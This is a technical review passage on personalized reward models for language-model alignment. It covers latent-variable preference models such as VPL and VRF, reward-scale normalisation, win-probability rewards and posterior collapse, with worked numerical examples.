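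Lee and colleagues use a product. VRF's pair network returns a separate normal distribution for each comparison, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ in each dimension, and the encoder multiplies these densities together. The result is again a normal distribution, with

1/s² = Σᵢ 1/sᵢ²  and  μ = s² × Σᵢ μᵢ/sᵢ²

The precision of a comparison is 1/sᵢ². The pooled precision is the sum of the individual precisions, and the pooled mean is the average of the individual means, weighted by precision. Precisions add because multiplying normal densities adds their logarithms. This pooling is Bayes' rule for the special case where each comparison's likelihood, as a function of z, has the shape of a normal density.

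Suppose three comparisons point to different places with unequal precision:

| Comparison added | Its mean | Its standard deviation | Its precision | Pooled mean | Pooled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| second | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| third | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

A plain average of the three means would be −0.2, on the other side of zero, because it gives the vague comparison at −2.0 as much weight as the precise one at 1.0. A comparison with a very large standard deviation has almost no effect on the product. For example, both types of pet user prefer birds to rabbits, so a bird-or-rabbit pair contains no information about the type, and the pair network can give it a very large standard deviation.

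### Does a narrow distribution mean a well-known user?

Every precision is positive, so each added comparison raises the total precision and narrows the pooled distribution. The width does not depend on the means. Suppose the comparison at −2.0 had a standard deviation of 0.5, making it as precise as the one at 1.0 that it contradicts. The pooled mean would move to −0.40 and the pooled standard deviation would fall to 0.33. The pooled standard deviation would also be 0.33 if the two comparisons agreed, both with a mean of 1.0.

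Under exact inference in the pet population, the variance of the type, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.09 after a dog choice and rises back to 0.25 after a subsequent cat choice. A product of normal distributions cannot reproduce that rise because it assumes that each comparison is a noisy measurement of one fixed number, with a known amount of noise. Under that assumption, even conflicting measurements narrow the estimate. The assumption is poor when a conflict suggests that the user might belong to either of two types.

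This affects how to read the widths that Lee and colleagues report for individual PRISM users. One user with three consistent comparisons has a width of 0.75, which they attribute to scarce data, and the formula supports that explanation. Of two users with ten comparisons each, the one whose choices are spread over five styles has a wider distribution, at 0.56, than the one whose choices are concentrated on two. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the first user's preferences. But the formula takes no account of disagreement between pairs, so the pair network must have assigned lower precision to each of this user's comparisons. If all dimensions are treated alike, each comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the user with three comparisons. The pair network may have learned that some kinds of choice reveal less about a person, but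 it processes one pair at a time and so cannot detect contradictions between pairs.

The width also depends heavily on the number of comparisons in the context. On PRISM, VRF's training contexts averaged three comparisons, but new users' contexts averaged 9.6. If the pairs are equally precise, the distributions at test time are only 56% as wide as those in training, even if the extra comparisons conflict.

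VRF makes limited use of the width of a user's distribution. To set the user's weights on the shared reward functions, it compares the user's distribution with one normal distribution per function, adding the squared differences in mean and in standard deviation. If the functions' distributions were all equally wide, the user's width would add the same amount to every distance and so would not affect the weights. A wide distribution therefore does not automatically spread a user's weight over more functions, although greater uncertainty should.

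Lee and colleagues checked VRF's predicted probabilities. On PRISM, the average cross-entropy was 0.635, compared with 0.686 for a shared reward model and 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. On TL;DR with 150 training comparisons per user, it was 0.720 for VRF and 0.728 for the shared model, both worse than guessing. The PRISM result shows that VRF's probabilities are better overall, but not that the width of a user's distribution is right, because VRF differs from the shared model in several other ways.

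VPL's encoder computes the standard deviation from all the pairs together, so it could in principle widen the distribution when the pairs conflict. Poddar and colleagues state that uninformative questions produce a high-variance posterior, and use this to explain why longer contexts helped a simulated robot that tidied a kitchen. In the control experiments, the KL weight moved between 0 and 1 during training, which pushed the encoder to keep the distribution wide when the pairs gave little information. The UF-P runs lacked this pressure because their KL weight was zero.

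### One cloud or several clusters

A standard normal prior treats the population as a single round cloud, with typical users near the centre. This suits tastes that vary by degree, but a population with a few distinct types would form separate clusters. On UF-P, where the prior had no influence on VPL, a two-dimensional projection of the latents showed a cluster for each type, so the likelihood term was enough to separate them. NP-BTL, which has no prior, also produced two clusters, and these became clearer as the contexts grew longer. When Kobalczyk and colleagues added truthfulness users as a third type, the latents for these users overlapped with those for honesty users, probably because the two attributes often lead to the same choice.

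VRF's mixture prior has eight clusters for PersonalLLM and TL;DR and twelve for PRISM, and a separate loss term keeps them apart. The encoder outputs a single normal distribution for each user, which fits poorly when a user could belong to either of two clusters. In the earlier example with clusters at +2 and −2, placing a user in one cluster gives a KL term of 0.69 nats, but a normal distribution centred halfway between them gives at least about 1.9 nats, because much of it falls in the gap. The KL term therefore pushes the encoder towards one type, even when a dog choice and a cat choice have left both equally likely. A more flexible posterior, such as the normalising flow in SPL, could cover both clusters.

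Lee and colleagues tested the pooling method and the prior by changing one component of VRF at a time. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over users seen in training and new users:

| Version of VRF | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| full model | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| mean pooling instead of the product | 94.9 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| standard normal prior instead of the mixture | 91.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
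| no KL term | 93.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

The pooling method makes little difference. Pooling with a product instead of a plain mean gains 0.4 to 0.7 points, and on TL;DR the full model's accuracy varied by more than that between random seeds. For new users alone, the gain was 1.0 point on PRISM and 0.1 on PersonalLLM.

The choice of prior matters more. With a standard normal prior, VRF's accuracy on PRISM was almost the same as that of a shared reward model (60.1%). On both PersonalLLM and PRISM, the standard normal prior was also worse than no KL term, so part of the mixture prior's advantage comes from avoiding the harm done by an unsuitable prior. The standard normal prior may do badly because it pulls all users towards the centre while the separation term pushes the reward functions' distributions outwards. Each user would then be about equally far from every function, and the functions would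 receive similar weights.

### Discrete types and the federated model

A more radical option is to make the latent discrete, so that each user belongs to one of a fixed number of types. The posterior is then a short list of probabilities, which can give two types 50% each without placing the user between them. But someone has to choose the number of types, and users with intermediate tastes don't fit any of them. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained NP-BTL on simulated users who weighted helpfulness and honesty in all proportions. Accuracy improved with longer contexts across the whole range, which supports using a continuous latent for such populations.

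*Latent Preference Coding* (2025) combines the two ideas by learning a set of discrete codes and mixing them with continuous weights. One network infers the weights from preference labels, and another learns to predict them from the prompt. The weights therefore represent what matters for a given prompt rather than what a given user likes.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, adapt VPL to federated learning, in which each device trains on its own comparisons and sends model updates to a server instead of the data. Despite the title, the latent is continuous, with 32 dimensions. The Gumbel-softmax applies to the prior, which is a mixture of the distributions that other devices have inferred for their users. Device j gets the weight

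wⱼ ∝ exp((log πⱼ + noiseⱼ) / τ)

where πⱼ is learned and the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution. The formula is a smooth substitute for picking one device at random, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. With two devices, π values of 0.7 and 0.3 and no noise, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature τ of 1. At τ = 0.1 the first device gets 99.98%, which is nearly a discrete choice. Koo and colleagues use τ = 1, so the mixture stays soft.

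The discrete part of the method is a pair of learned points in the latent space, called prototypes. The server sorts the devices into two clusters of balanced size, and a loss term pulls each device's latents towards the prototype of its cluster. The number of clusters was known in advance, because half of the simulated users had only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. In another test, eight of ten users were of one type. Clusters of equal size would have assigned at least three users to the wrong prototype, yet the results hardly changed. This suggests that the prototypes contribute less than the design implies.

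The method also summarises a user's comparisons differently from VRF. It averages the means of the individual comparisons and takes the variance of the latents sampled for them. For the three comparisons in the table of precisions, this would give a standard deviation of about 1.85, compared with 0.44 for the product. Contradictory choices widen this distribution, and extra comparisons don't systematically narrow it, so its width measures how varied the user's choices are rather than how uncertain the model is about a stable preference.

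A more serious problem is the way the latent enters the prediction. The model reads a prompt that contains both responses, labelled A and B, and produces a score, or logit, for each letter. The latent then adds an adjustment:

logits(A, B given z) = base logits(A, B) + f(z)

The function f does not take the responses as input, so for a given z it shifts the choice towards one letter by a fixed amount δ, whatever the responses contain. Suppose the base logits favour a cautious answer over a detailed one by 1, in whichever position it appears, and a user's latent adds δ = 2 in favour of A. The model gives the cautious answer a 95% chance when it is response A and a 27% chance when it is response B, which averages to 61%. With δ = −2 the two figures change places and the average is the same. In general, the average over the two positions is

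½ [σ(g + δ) + σ(g − δ)]

where g is the base gap. This is above 50% exactly when g is positive, for every value of δ. All users therefore favour the same response once position is averaged out. As published, the equation can express a preference for the letter A or B but not for helpful or harmless content.

The training loss can still fall because the encoder receives the same labelled pair whose label the model must predict. The encoder's input is the winner's hidden state minus the loser's. Responses A and B occupy different places in the prompt, so their hidden states probably differ systematically, and the sign of the difference can reveal whether A or B won. The latent can then pass that label directly to f, which does not help predict a new comparison.

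Koo and colleagues still report gains. With ten users and a small Qwen model, their method's win rate against the untuned chatbot was 66.5% for helpfulness and 89.2% for harmlessness, compared with 62.2% and 84.6% for a plain federated version of VPL. These figures come from a chatbot trained in a second stage and do not measure how well the model predicts each user's choices. Each evaluation also used at most 30 prompts, so a single prompt can change the win rate by more than three points. If the code matches the equations, the gains cannot come from a content preference in the latent-conditioned scores. VPL's reward model does not have this limitation because it feeds the latent z and the response's embedding into the same nonlinear network, which lets the effect of z depend on what the response contains.

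## The reward model and the scale of its rewards

A latent can personalise rewards only if its effect depends on the item, as the problem with the federated model illustrates. VPL and VRF achieve this in different ways, and SPL does so by using the latent to modulate the item's features.

### Joining the latent to the item

Poddar and colleagues attach z to the embedding of the prompt and response, and pass the result through a small network that returns one number. They also fine-tune the language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only small additions to the weights. Unlike ordinary reward models, theirs needed at least one full pass through the data to fit.

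A network with two hidden units is enough for the pet population. Let e be +1 for a dog text and −1 for a cat text, and let z be +1 for a dog person and −1 for a cat person. The function

r(e, z) = max(0, e + z − 1) + max(0, −e − z − 1)

equals 1 when the text matches the person and 0 when it does not. At z = 0 both texts get a reward of 0. At z = 0.5 the dog text leads by 0.5, and at z = 2 it leads by 2. The position of the latent therefore sets the size of a user's rewards as well as their direction, and nothing in this design keeps the size similar across users.

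### Mixing shared reward functions

In VRF, Lee and colleagues compute a user's reward for an item as a weighted average:

r(item, z) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(item)

Each φₖ is a reward function that all users share, and the weights wₖ are positive and sum to one. A single network on top of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, computes all the functions for an item in one pass. Scoring the same item for another user then takes only a new weighted average. Lee and colleagues tried between 4 and 20 functions, and accuracy peaked at 8 or 12, depending on the dataset.

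The weights come from the distance between the user's distribution and a normal distribution attached to each function. Lee and colleagues use the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let the user have mean μ and standard deviation s, let function k have μₖ and sₖ, and let D be the number of latent dimensions. Then

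Wₖ² = (‖μ − μₖ‖² + ‖s − sₖ‖²) / D

wₖ = exp(−Wₖ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Wⱼ²/τ)

Suppose two functions lie at +1 and −1 in one dimension, a user lies at 0.2, and all three are equally wide. The squared distances from the user to the functions are 0.64 and 1.44. The weights are 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature τ of 1, and 0.9997 and 0.0003 at τ = 0.1. Lee and colleagues chose between these two temperatures by search. The temperature largely determines whether a user near the middle gets a blend or a single function.

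If the functions differ in width, the user's width also affects the weights. For example, if a user with a standard deviation of 0.5 is exactly halfway between two functions with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, the narrow function gets 73% of the weight at τ = 1, only because its width matches the user's. If the user's standard deviation were 1.5, the wide function would get 73% instead. Uncertainty about a user's type therefore shifts the user towards a particular taste, and it is not obvious that it should.

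The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a user's reward always lies between the lowest and the highest of the shared rewards. This limits how much users' reward scales can differ. Because weights can't be negative, a taste for formal answers and a taste for casual ones need separate reward functions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* allows any real weights, so a single formality function can serve both tastes with opposite signs. With unrestricted weights, however, doubling every user's weights and halving the shared functions changes no prediction. The paper handles this ambiguity by penalising the squared length of the weight vector.

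The penalty shrinks rewards most for new users. Suppose one shared function gives a reward gap of 1 on every pair, the penalty is half the squared weight, and a user always picks the item with the higher score. The best-fitting weight is 0.40 after one answer and 1.63 after ten, so the rewards become about four times as large even though the user's taste hasn't changed.

### VRF's loss and its calibration

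VRF's loss shrinks the predicted reward gap when the shared functions disagree about a pair. For example, suppose a user has equal weights on two functions, whose gaps for a pair are +3 and −1. The weighted mean gap is 1 and the variance is 4. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would predict σ(1), or 73%. The correction described earlier divides the mean gap by √(1 + 4π/8) = 1.60, which lowers the prediction to 65%.

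Whether 65% is better depends on what the weights mean. If they are probabilities that the user follows one function or the other, the exact prediction is the average of σ(3) and σ(−1), which is 61%, and VRF's correction moves the prediction closer to it. If the user is known to have a mixed taste, the gap is certain and 73% is right. The loss treats the gap as uncertain in both cases. The simulated users in PersonalLLM have mixed tastes by construction, although at the most diverse setting nearly all the weight usually falls on one component.

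Lee and colleagues prove that a pair's gradient vanishes as its variance grows. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the variance. When the model predicts the user's choice correctly, disagreement among the reward functions raises the loss (from 0.31 to 0.43 in the example), so training pushes them towards agreement. When the prediction is wrong by the same margin, disagreement lowers the loss from 1.31 to 1.05.

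Replacing this loss with the ordinary one reduced VRF's accuracy by 2.7 points on PersonalLLM, 1.8 on TL;DR and 3.6 on PRISM. Removing the term that keeps the functions' distributions apart reduced it by 3.6, 1.7 and 3.6 points, respectively. Either change lowered accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below the 60.1% of a shared reward model, so VRF's advantage with PRISM's real users depends on both parts of the training loss.

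Lee and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted predictions into ten bins by predicted probability and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of choices that matched. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

| Dataset | Shared Bradley-Terry model | VRF |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 0.016 | 0.010 |
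| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per user | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | 0.116 | 0.122 |

The improvement on PRISM is large. On PersonalLLM the difference is smaller than VRF's variation between random seeds, and on TL;DR it disappears with more data per annotator.

Like the earlier cross-entropy results, these figures do not show how much the encoder's posterior contributes. The variance correction moves every prediction towards 50%, which helps any overconfident model, whether or not the variance reflects real uncertainty. Dividing the shared model's rewards by one well-chosen constant would do the same. On PRISM, a forecaster that always gave the shared model's pick a 60.1% chance would have a cross-entropy of 0.673, lower than the shared model's 0.686. VRF's cross-entropy of 0.635 is also lower than the 0.665 of the best constant forecast at VRF's accuracy,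 so its probabilities do distinguish easy choices from hard ones. A fair test of the posterior would compare VRF with a rescaled shared model and with VRF trained on the ordinary loss.

### What comparisons reveal about rewards

Calibration depends partly on the scale of the rewards. If all the reward gaps are twice as large as they should be, accuracy does not change but the predicted probabilities are too extreme. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how far several kinds of data can determine a reward function, including its scale. They ask which changes to the function leave the data the same, and whether those changes matter for the intended use.

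Adding a constant to all of a user's rewards doesn't change the model's predictions, but multiplying the rewards does. For example, doubling a reward gap of 1 between two options raises the predicted probability that the user chooses the higher-reward option from 73% to 88%. The scale can therefore be determined from unlimited noisy choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues that the choice probabilities determine the total reward of every sequence of states up to an additive constant.

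However, this scale is relative to the noise in the person's choices. Someone who picks their favourite 90% of the time gets a reward gap of 2.2, and someone who does so 99% of the time gets 4.6. The second person may care more, or may only choose more carefully. Comparisons cannot distinguish these explanations, so even a perfectly fitted scale does not measure how much one person cares relative to another.

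Noise-free choices reveal only the order of the items. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example where the order isn't enough to identify the best action. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better on average only if the win is worth more than 10. But a noise-free user prefers any win, however small, to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss, so no number of these comparisons can show whether the win is worth more than 10.

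Maximum likelihood does not determine a scale for such data, because larger gaps always reduce the loss. The loss on a correct prediction is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. In the simplest case, where gradient descent adjusts one gap directly, each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the gap. If 1% of the labels contradict the rest, the gap stops growing at 4.6, where the loss is lowest. A few contradictory labels for one preference type and none for another can therefore give the two types very different scales.

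VPL's experiments fit this description. The simulated users in UF-P choose without noise, and so do those in the maze, who always prefer the state closer to their goal. VPL's KL term acts on the encoder and does not directly limit the rewards. Noise in the drawn latents can limit the rewards indirectly, because a large gap between two rewards produces a large loss when a drawn latent ranks the pair wrongly, but the UF-P runs had no KL penalty to keep that noise from shrinking.

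*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) puts a KL penalty on the predicted preference. If p is the predicted probability of the observed choice, then near p = 1 the penalty's push against a larger reward gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p). It is ten times as strong at 0.999 as at 0.99. The likelihood's push toward a larger gap shrinks as p rises, so the gap settles at a finite value. VRF's loss has a similar effect, but only on pairs on which the shared functions disagree. In the example with gaps of +3 and −1, multiplying every reward by ten raises the prediction only from 65% to 69%.

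Poddar and colleagues illustrate the scale problem with two reward functions that have the same likelihood. One gives two states rewards of 100 and 50, and the other gives them 50 and 0. But both gaps are 50, so the rewards differ by a constant shift, not in scale. Comparing rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 10 and 5 would show a difference in scale. The likelihoods for those gaps, 50 and 5, are not exactly equal, but the losses on a correct prediction differ by less than 0.007.

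### Why unequal scales harm a shared policy

If a user has their own policy, multiplying their rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. The scale matters when users share a policy's parameters, learning rate or penalties. Suppose the reward model gives three items rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 20 and 40 for another. Switching from the worst item to the best raises the training objective by 2 for the first user and by 40 for the second. When the network cannot serve both well, training favours the second user, although both may have equally strong preferences.

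Chatbot training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and no single penalty weight suits both users. If the original model picks the three items equally often and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy picks each item with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). With λ = 1, the first user gets their favourite 67% of the time and the second user gets theirs practically always. With λ = 20, the second user gets their favourite 67% of the time, but the first gets theirs only 35% of the time, barely more than the 33% before training.

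Shifts in the reward can also cause difficulties in tasks with many steps. Poddar and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so adding 50 to the reward at every step can add 5,000 to the long-run value of a state. A single value network has to fit such values for all latents.

The problem also arises when training on mixed tasks. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a system to choose a language model for each query, reports that datasets with larger rewards can dominate training, so it normalises the training signal within each dataset. Poddar and colleagues add that, with preferences, unequal scales also make it hard to find the states on which users disagree, because the rewards are not comparable.

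### Win probability as a reward

The solution that Poddar and colleagues chose is to replace each reward with a probability. For a fixed set C of other items, the win-probability reward is

r_win(s, z) = (1/|C|) Σ over s′ in C of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z))

This is the item's average predicted chance of being preferred to the members of C by a user with latent z. It is the Borda count from the discussion of pooled rewards, computed for one user instead of the whole population. The algorithm for the control tasks has four steps:

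1. Draw 1,000 states at random from the recorded data to form C.
2. For each recorded trajectory, draw a latent z from the prior.
3. Give each state in the trajectory its win-probability reward under that z.
4. Train one policy on all the relabelled trajectories, with z as an input.

The maze data contain 4 million steps, so relabelling takes about 4 billion comparisons. If the reward model scores the 1,000 states once per latent, each comparison takes little compute because only the logistic function remains to be evaluated.

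For the two users above, each item's win-probability reward is its average probability of beating the other two items. The first user's best item wins with probabilities σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(1) = 0.73, so its reward is 0.81. The three rewards are 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81 for the first user and 0.00, 0.50 and 1.00 for the second. The second user's range is now 1.6 times the first's (1.0 versus 0.61), down from 20 times. Both users' rewards average 0.5 because the two items' win probabilities in each comparison sum to 1.

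The formula limits large scales but does not raise small ones. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would give a range of only 0.07, about a thirteenth of the second user's. Poddar and colleagues describe the scaling as consistent across latents. That is true of the limits, 0 and 1, but the range that rewards cover still varies between users.

The method resembles self-play preference optimisation (SPO), and Poddar and colleagues call the combination VPL-SPO. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward a trajectory by its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 of the policy's own recent trajectories. Unlike Poddar and colleagues, they aimed to handle cyclic preferences, such as a majority that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single reward function can represent. In VPL each latent has an ordinary reward function,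 so a single user's predicted preferences never form a cycle, and VPL takes only the bounded reward from SPO.

SPO's comparison queue improves along with the policy, so the reward keeps distinguishing good trajectories from slightly better ones. VPL's comparison set C stays fixed, which suits training on recorded data. But once a policy reaches states that beat nearly all of C, further improvement barely increases the reward.

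### The normalisation experiment

In the maze, Poddar and colleagues compared the win-probability reward with unscaled rewards and two simpler normalisations. "Batch normalisation" divided each reward by the average reward over a sample of states for the same latent. "Maximum normalisation" divided all rewards by the maximum reward for any latent. The win-probability reward had the highest success rate, unscaled rewards and maximum normalisation did decently, and batch normalisation did very badly. In a second task, where a robot arm places a box, maximum normalisation did about as well as win probabilities.

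The two example users show why the results might differ. Subtracting 3 from the first user's rewards, as in the last column, changes none of the predicted choices. The maximum in the third row comes from the second user.

| Reward | First user | Second user | First user, shifted by −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unscaled | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 20, 40 | −3, −2, −1 |
| divided by the user's mean | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |
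| divided by the overall maximum | 0, 0.025, 0.05 | 0, 0.5, 1 | −0.075, −0.05, −0.025 |
| user's mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| win probability | 0.19, 0.50, 0.81 | 0.00, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.19, 0.50, 0.81 |

Dividing rewards by their mean fails because comparisons don't determine the rewards' additive constant, so their mean is arbitrary. If the mean is negative, the division reverses the user's ranking, and if it is close to zero, the rewards become extremely large. This probably explains the very poor result.

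The decent performance of maximum normalisation is harder to reconcile with the argument about unequal scales. If the maximum is taken over all latents, as the description suggests, dividing by it preserves the 20-fold difference between the users. In that case, the overall size of the rewards may have mattered more than the differences between users.

The experiment also leaves out standardisation, the fourth row of the table, which is the most obvious alternative to win probabilities. Standardisation removes both the shift and the scale but keeps the relative spacing of a user's rewards. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation, which could be computed for any latent from the same 1,000 states. The maze result therefore shows that win probabilities beat two weak alternatives, but not whether they beat a good one such as standardisation.

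The scale of the rewards does not matter for many other results. The accuracy figures for language models depend only on which item has the higher reward. In the household tasks, the robot makes one choice, the option with the highest reward, so Poddar and colleagues did not need to scale the rewards.

### What win probabilities lose

For a given user and comparison set, an item with a higher reward always has a higher win probability, so using win probabilities as rewards preserves the ranking. It preserves strength of preference only where the probabilities are far from 0 and 1. For two items, reward gaps of 0.4 and 2.2 give win-probability ranges of 0.2 and 0.8, which still shows that one preference is stronger or more consistent than the other. Gaps of 20 and 200 both give a range of 1. For a user with very large gaps, the win-probability reward is the share of the comparison set that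 an item beats. Compressing these gaps loses no real information if they came only from noise-free labels, but if they reflect how much is at stake for the user, the policy can no longer take that into account.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) compares ways to normalise an unbounded reward for language-model agents and reports a related trade-off. Unnormalised rewards produced large updates that could destabilise learning, but squashing them with the tanh function removed useful variation. The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so a win probability against a single item would have the same weakness. Averaging over 1,000 varied items reduces this problem, because an item whose reward is far from that of one comparison item is usually close to that of another.

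The reward also depends on which outcomes are in the comparison set. Suppose a user's rewards for three outcomes are 0, 3 and 6, and the policy can choose either the middle outcome or a gamble with an equal chance of the other two. On the original rewards, the options tie at 3. If the comparison set contains only the worst outcome, the middle one earns 0.95 and the gamble 0.75. If it contains only the best, the middle one earns 0.05 and the gamble 0.25. Changing the comparison set therefore changes which option is better, even though the user's preferences stay the same. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining a chatbot's win rate only against a stated reference policy. It also points out that a win rate does not require the Bradley-Terry model, so a network that compares two answers directly could supply one.

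VPL's fixed set of 1,000 states does not carry over directly to chatbots, which need a different comparison set for every prompt. When each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt changes no prediction, and a win probability against answers to other prompts has no clear meaning. Swamy and colleagues note that their queue works only without prompts, and that a language model would have to produce and compare several answers to each prompt.

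### Normalising rewards for each user

Recent work on language models mostly keeps the raw rewards and normalises them during policy training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward model scores all the answers in a group for the same user, this already removes the shift and scale of that user's rewards.

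Pooling users within a group removes this benefit. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) splits the resulting error into a baseline mismatch, from subtracting the wrong mean, and a scale mismatch, from dividing by the wrong standard deviation. For the two example users, the pooled mean is 10.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 15.0. The first user's favourite item then scores −0.57, so training makes it less likely, although it would score +1.22 with that user's own statistics.

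*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) normalises rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for each preference group, collected throughout training. This avoids a weakness of GRPO, which exaggerates trivial differences by normalising within one set of answers. If two answers have rewards of 0.30 and 0.32, GRPO gives them −1 and +1. If the preference group's past rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the new method gives them 0 and 0.2.

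Wang and colleagues tested the method on predicting which film a user would watch next, with users sorted into clusters:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Group-specific history | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL was about as accurate on average but served the clusters much less evenly. The new method's gains disappeared when users were assigned to clusters at random, so the statistics have to come from users who are alike. This test rewarded naming the right film in the right format, and the possible range of rewards was the same for everyone. The result therefore supports normalising by preference group, but it doesn't show whether the method corrects arbitrary scales in a reward model fitted to comparisons.

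*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) normalises rewards per item rather than per user. It subtracts each item's average reward over a sample of users, and in one version also divides by the standard deviation, to remove the part of the reward that does not depend on the user. Unlike shifting or rescaling each user's rewards, this can change which item a user ranks first, and it gives badly wrong rankings if the users' scales differ. The average rewards of the three example items are 0, 10.5 and 21. Subtracting them leaves the first user with 0, −9.5 and −19, so that user's favourite item now ranks last.

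## Posterior collapse, when the reward model ignores the latent

In posterior collapse, a variational reward model learns nothing about individual users. The encoder returns almost the same distribution for every context, usually the prior, and the reward model gives an item the same reward whatever the latent is. The result is a single Bradley-Terry model shared by all users. The loss curve may still look normal, because the loss also falls when a shared model learns what users have in common.

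Kim and Kim, who presented SPL at ICLR 2026, were the first to report posterior collapse in preference learning. They found it in VPL.

Collapse does harm only when users disagree and their contexts reveal how they differ. When Poddar and colleagues trained on UF-P-4's honesty users alone, VPL predicted 77.2% of choices correctly and a shared model predicted 77.0%. These users were all of one type, so the latent could not improve the predictions.

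### Signs of collapse

The most direct sign of collapse is a posterior equal to the prior. In the collapsing VPL runs that Kim and Kim tracked, the encoder's means and log-variances varied early in training and then drifted to zero. Those values give a standard normal distribution, which is the prior, so the KL term also fell to zero.

A second sign is the number of active units, the latent dimensions whose posterior mean varies across users:

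AU = number of dimensions u with Var(μᵤ) > δ

Kim and Kim set δ to 0.005 and report active units (AU) as a share of the latent's 1,024 dimensions, so a dimension counts as active if its mean has a standard deviation above about 0.07 across the evaluation contexts. With zero active units, every user gets nearly the same mean.

This count has two weaknesses. It depends on the scale of the latent, which a very small KL weight barely constrains. If the encoder halves its outputs and the reward model doubles its inputs, no prediction changes, but a variance of 0.008 becomes 0.002 and the dimension is counted as inactive. The count also includes dimensions that vary for reasons unrelated to preferences. Two users who compare different texts can get different means even if the encoder's output doesn't depend on which text each of them chose.

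To test whether the reward model uses the latent, Kim and Kim scored each choice once with the encoder's latent and once with random noise from the prior, then compared the log-probabilities. The difference stayed negligible in the collapsing runs but persisted in the SPL runs.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers people's values from survey answers with a model built on VPL. It replaces a person's latent with more realistic substitutes, either the population's average latent or another person's. On the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, predictions were 8.7 percentage points more accurate with a person's own latent than with another person's.

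Replacing a user's latent with an uninformative one measures something different from replacing it with another person's. Suppose 70% of people are dog people, 30% are cat people, and everyone picks their own animal 90% of the time. A model that identifies the user's type predicts correctly 90% of the time. With an uninformative latent, it can predict dogs for everyone and be right 66% of the time. With a random other person's latent, it is right only 56% of the time. The gain from personalisation is the 24-point drop with the uninformative latent. The 34-point drop with another person's latent also includes the harm done by treating some people as the wrong type.

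Swapping the winner and loser in every context pair changes the choices but not the texts, so it tests whether the encoder uses the choices. On Pets, Kim and Kim found that in a collapsed VPL encoder based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the swap left the means and log-variances unchanged. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the swap reversed the means.

In their main results, VPL reaches 75% accuracy on Pets with the larger model, compared with 61% for a shared model. A fully collapsed model should not have that advantage, so the swap test may have used a run with different settings.

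### Explanations from text autoencoders

Researchers first studied collapse in variational autoencoders for text, which compress a sentence into a latent and reconstruct it word by word. They have offered four main explanations for collapse.

The first cause of collapse is pressure from the KL term. Early in training, the latent carries little information that helps the reconstruction, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink the KL term to zero. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) introduced KL annealing, which raises the KL weight from 0 to 1 so that the encoder can learn something before the penalty takes full effect. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), annealing usually has to be combined with another technique or early stopping, because otherwise the KL term still vanishes once the weight reaches 1.

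The second explanation is that the decoder is too strong. A text decoder receives the preceding words and can often predict the next one without the latent. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* therefore hides some of those words at random during training. Koo and colleagues use a similar technique in their federated version of VPL. For a small Qwen model whose own scores already strongly favored one response over the other, they removed those scores in half of the training steps, leaving only the latent for predicting the choice.

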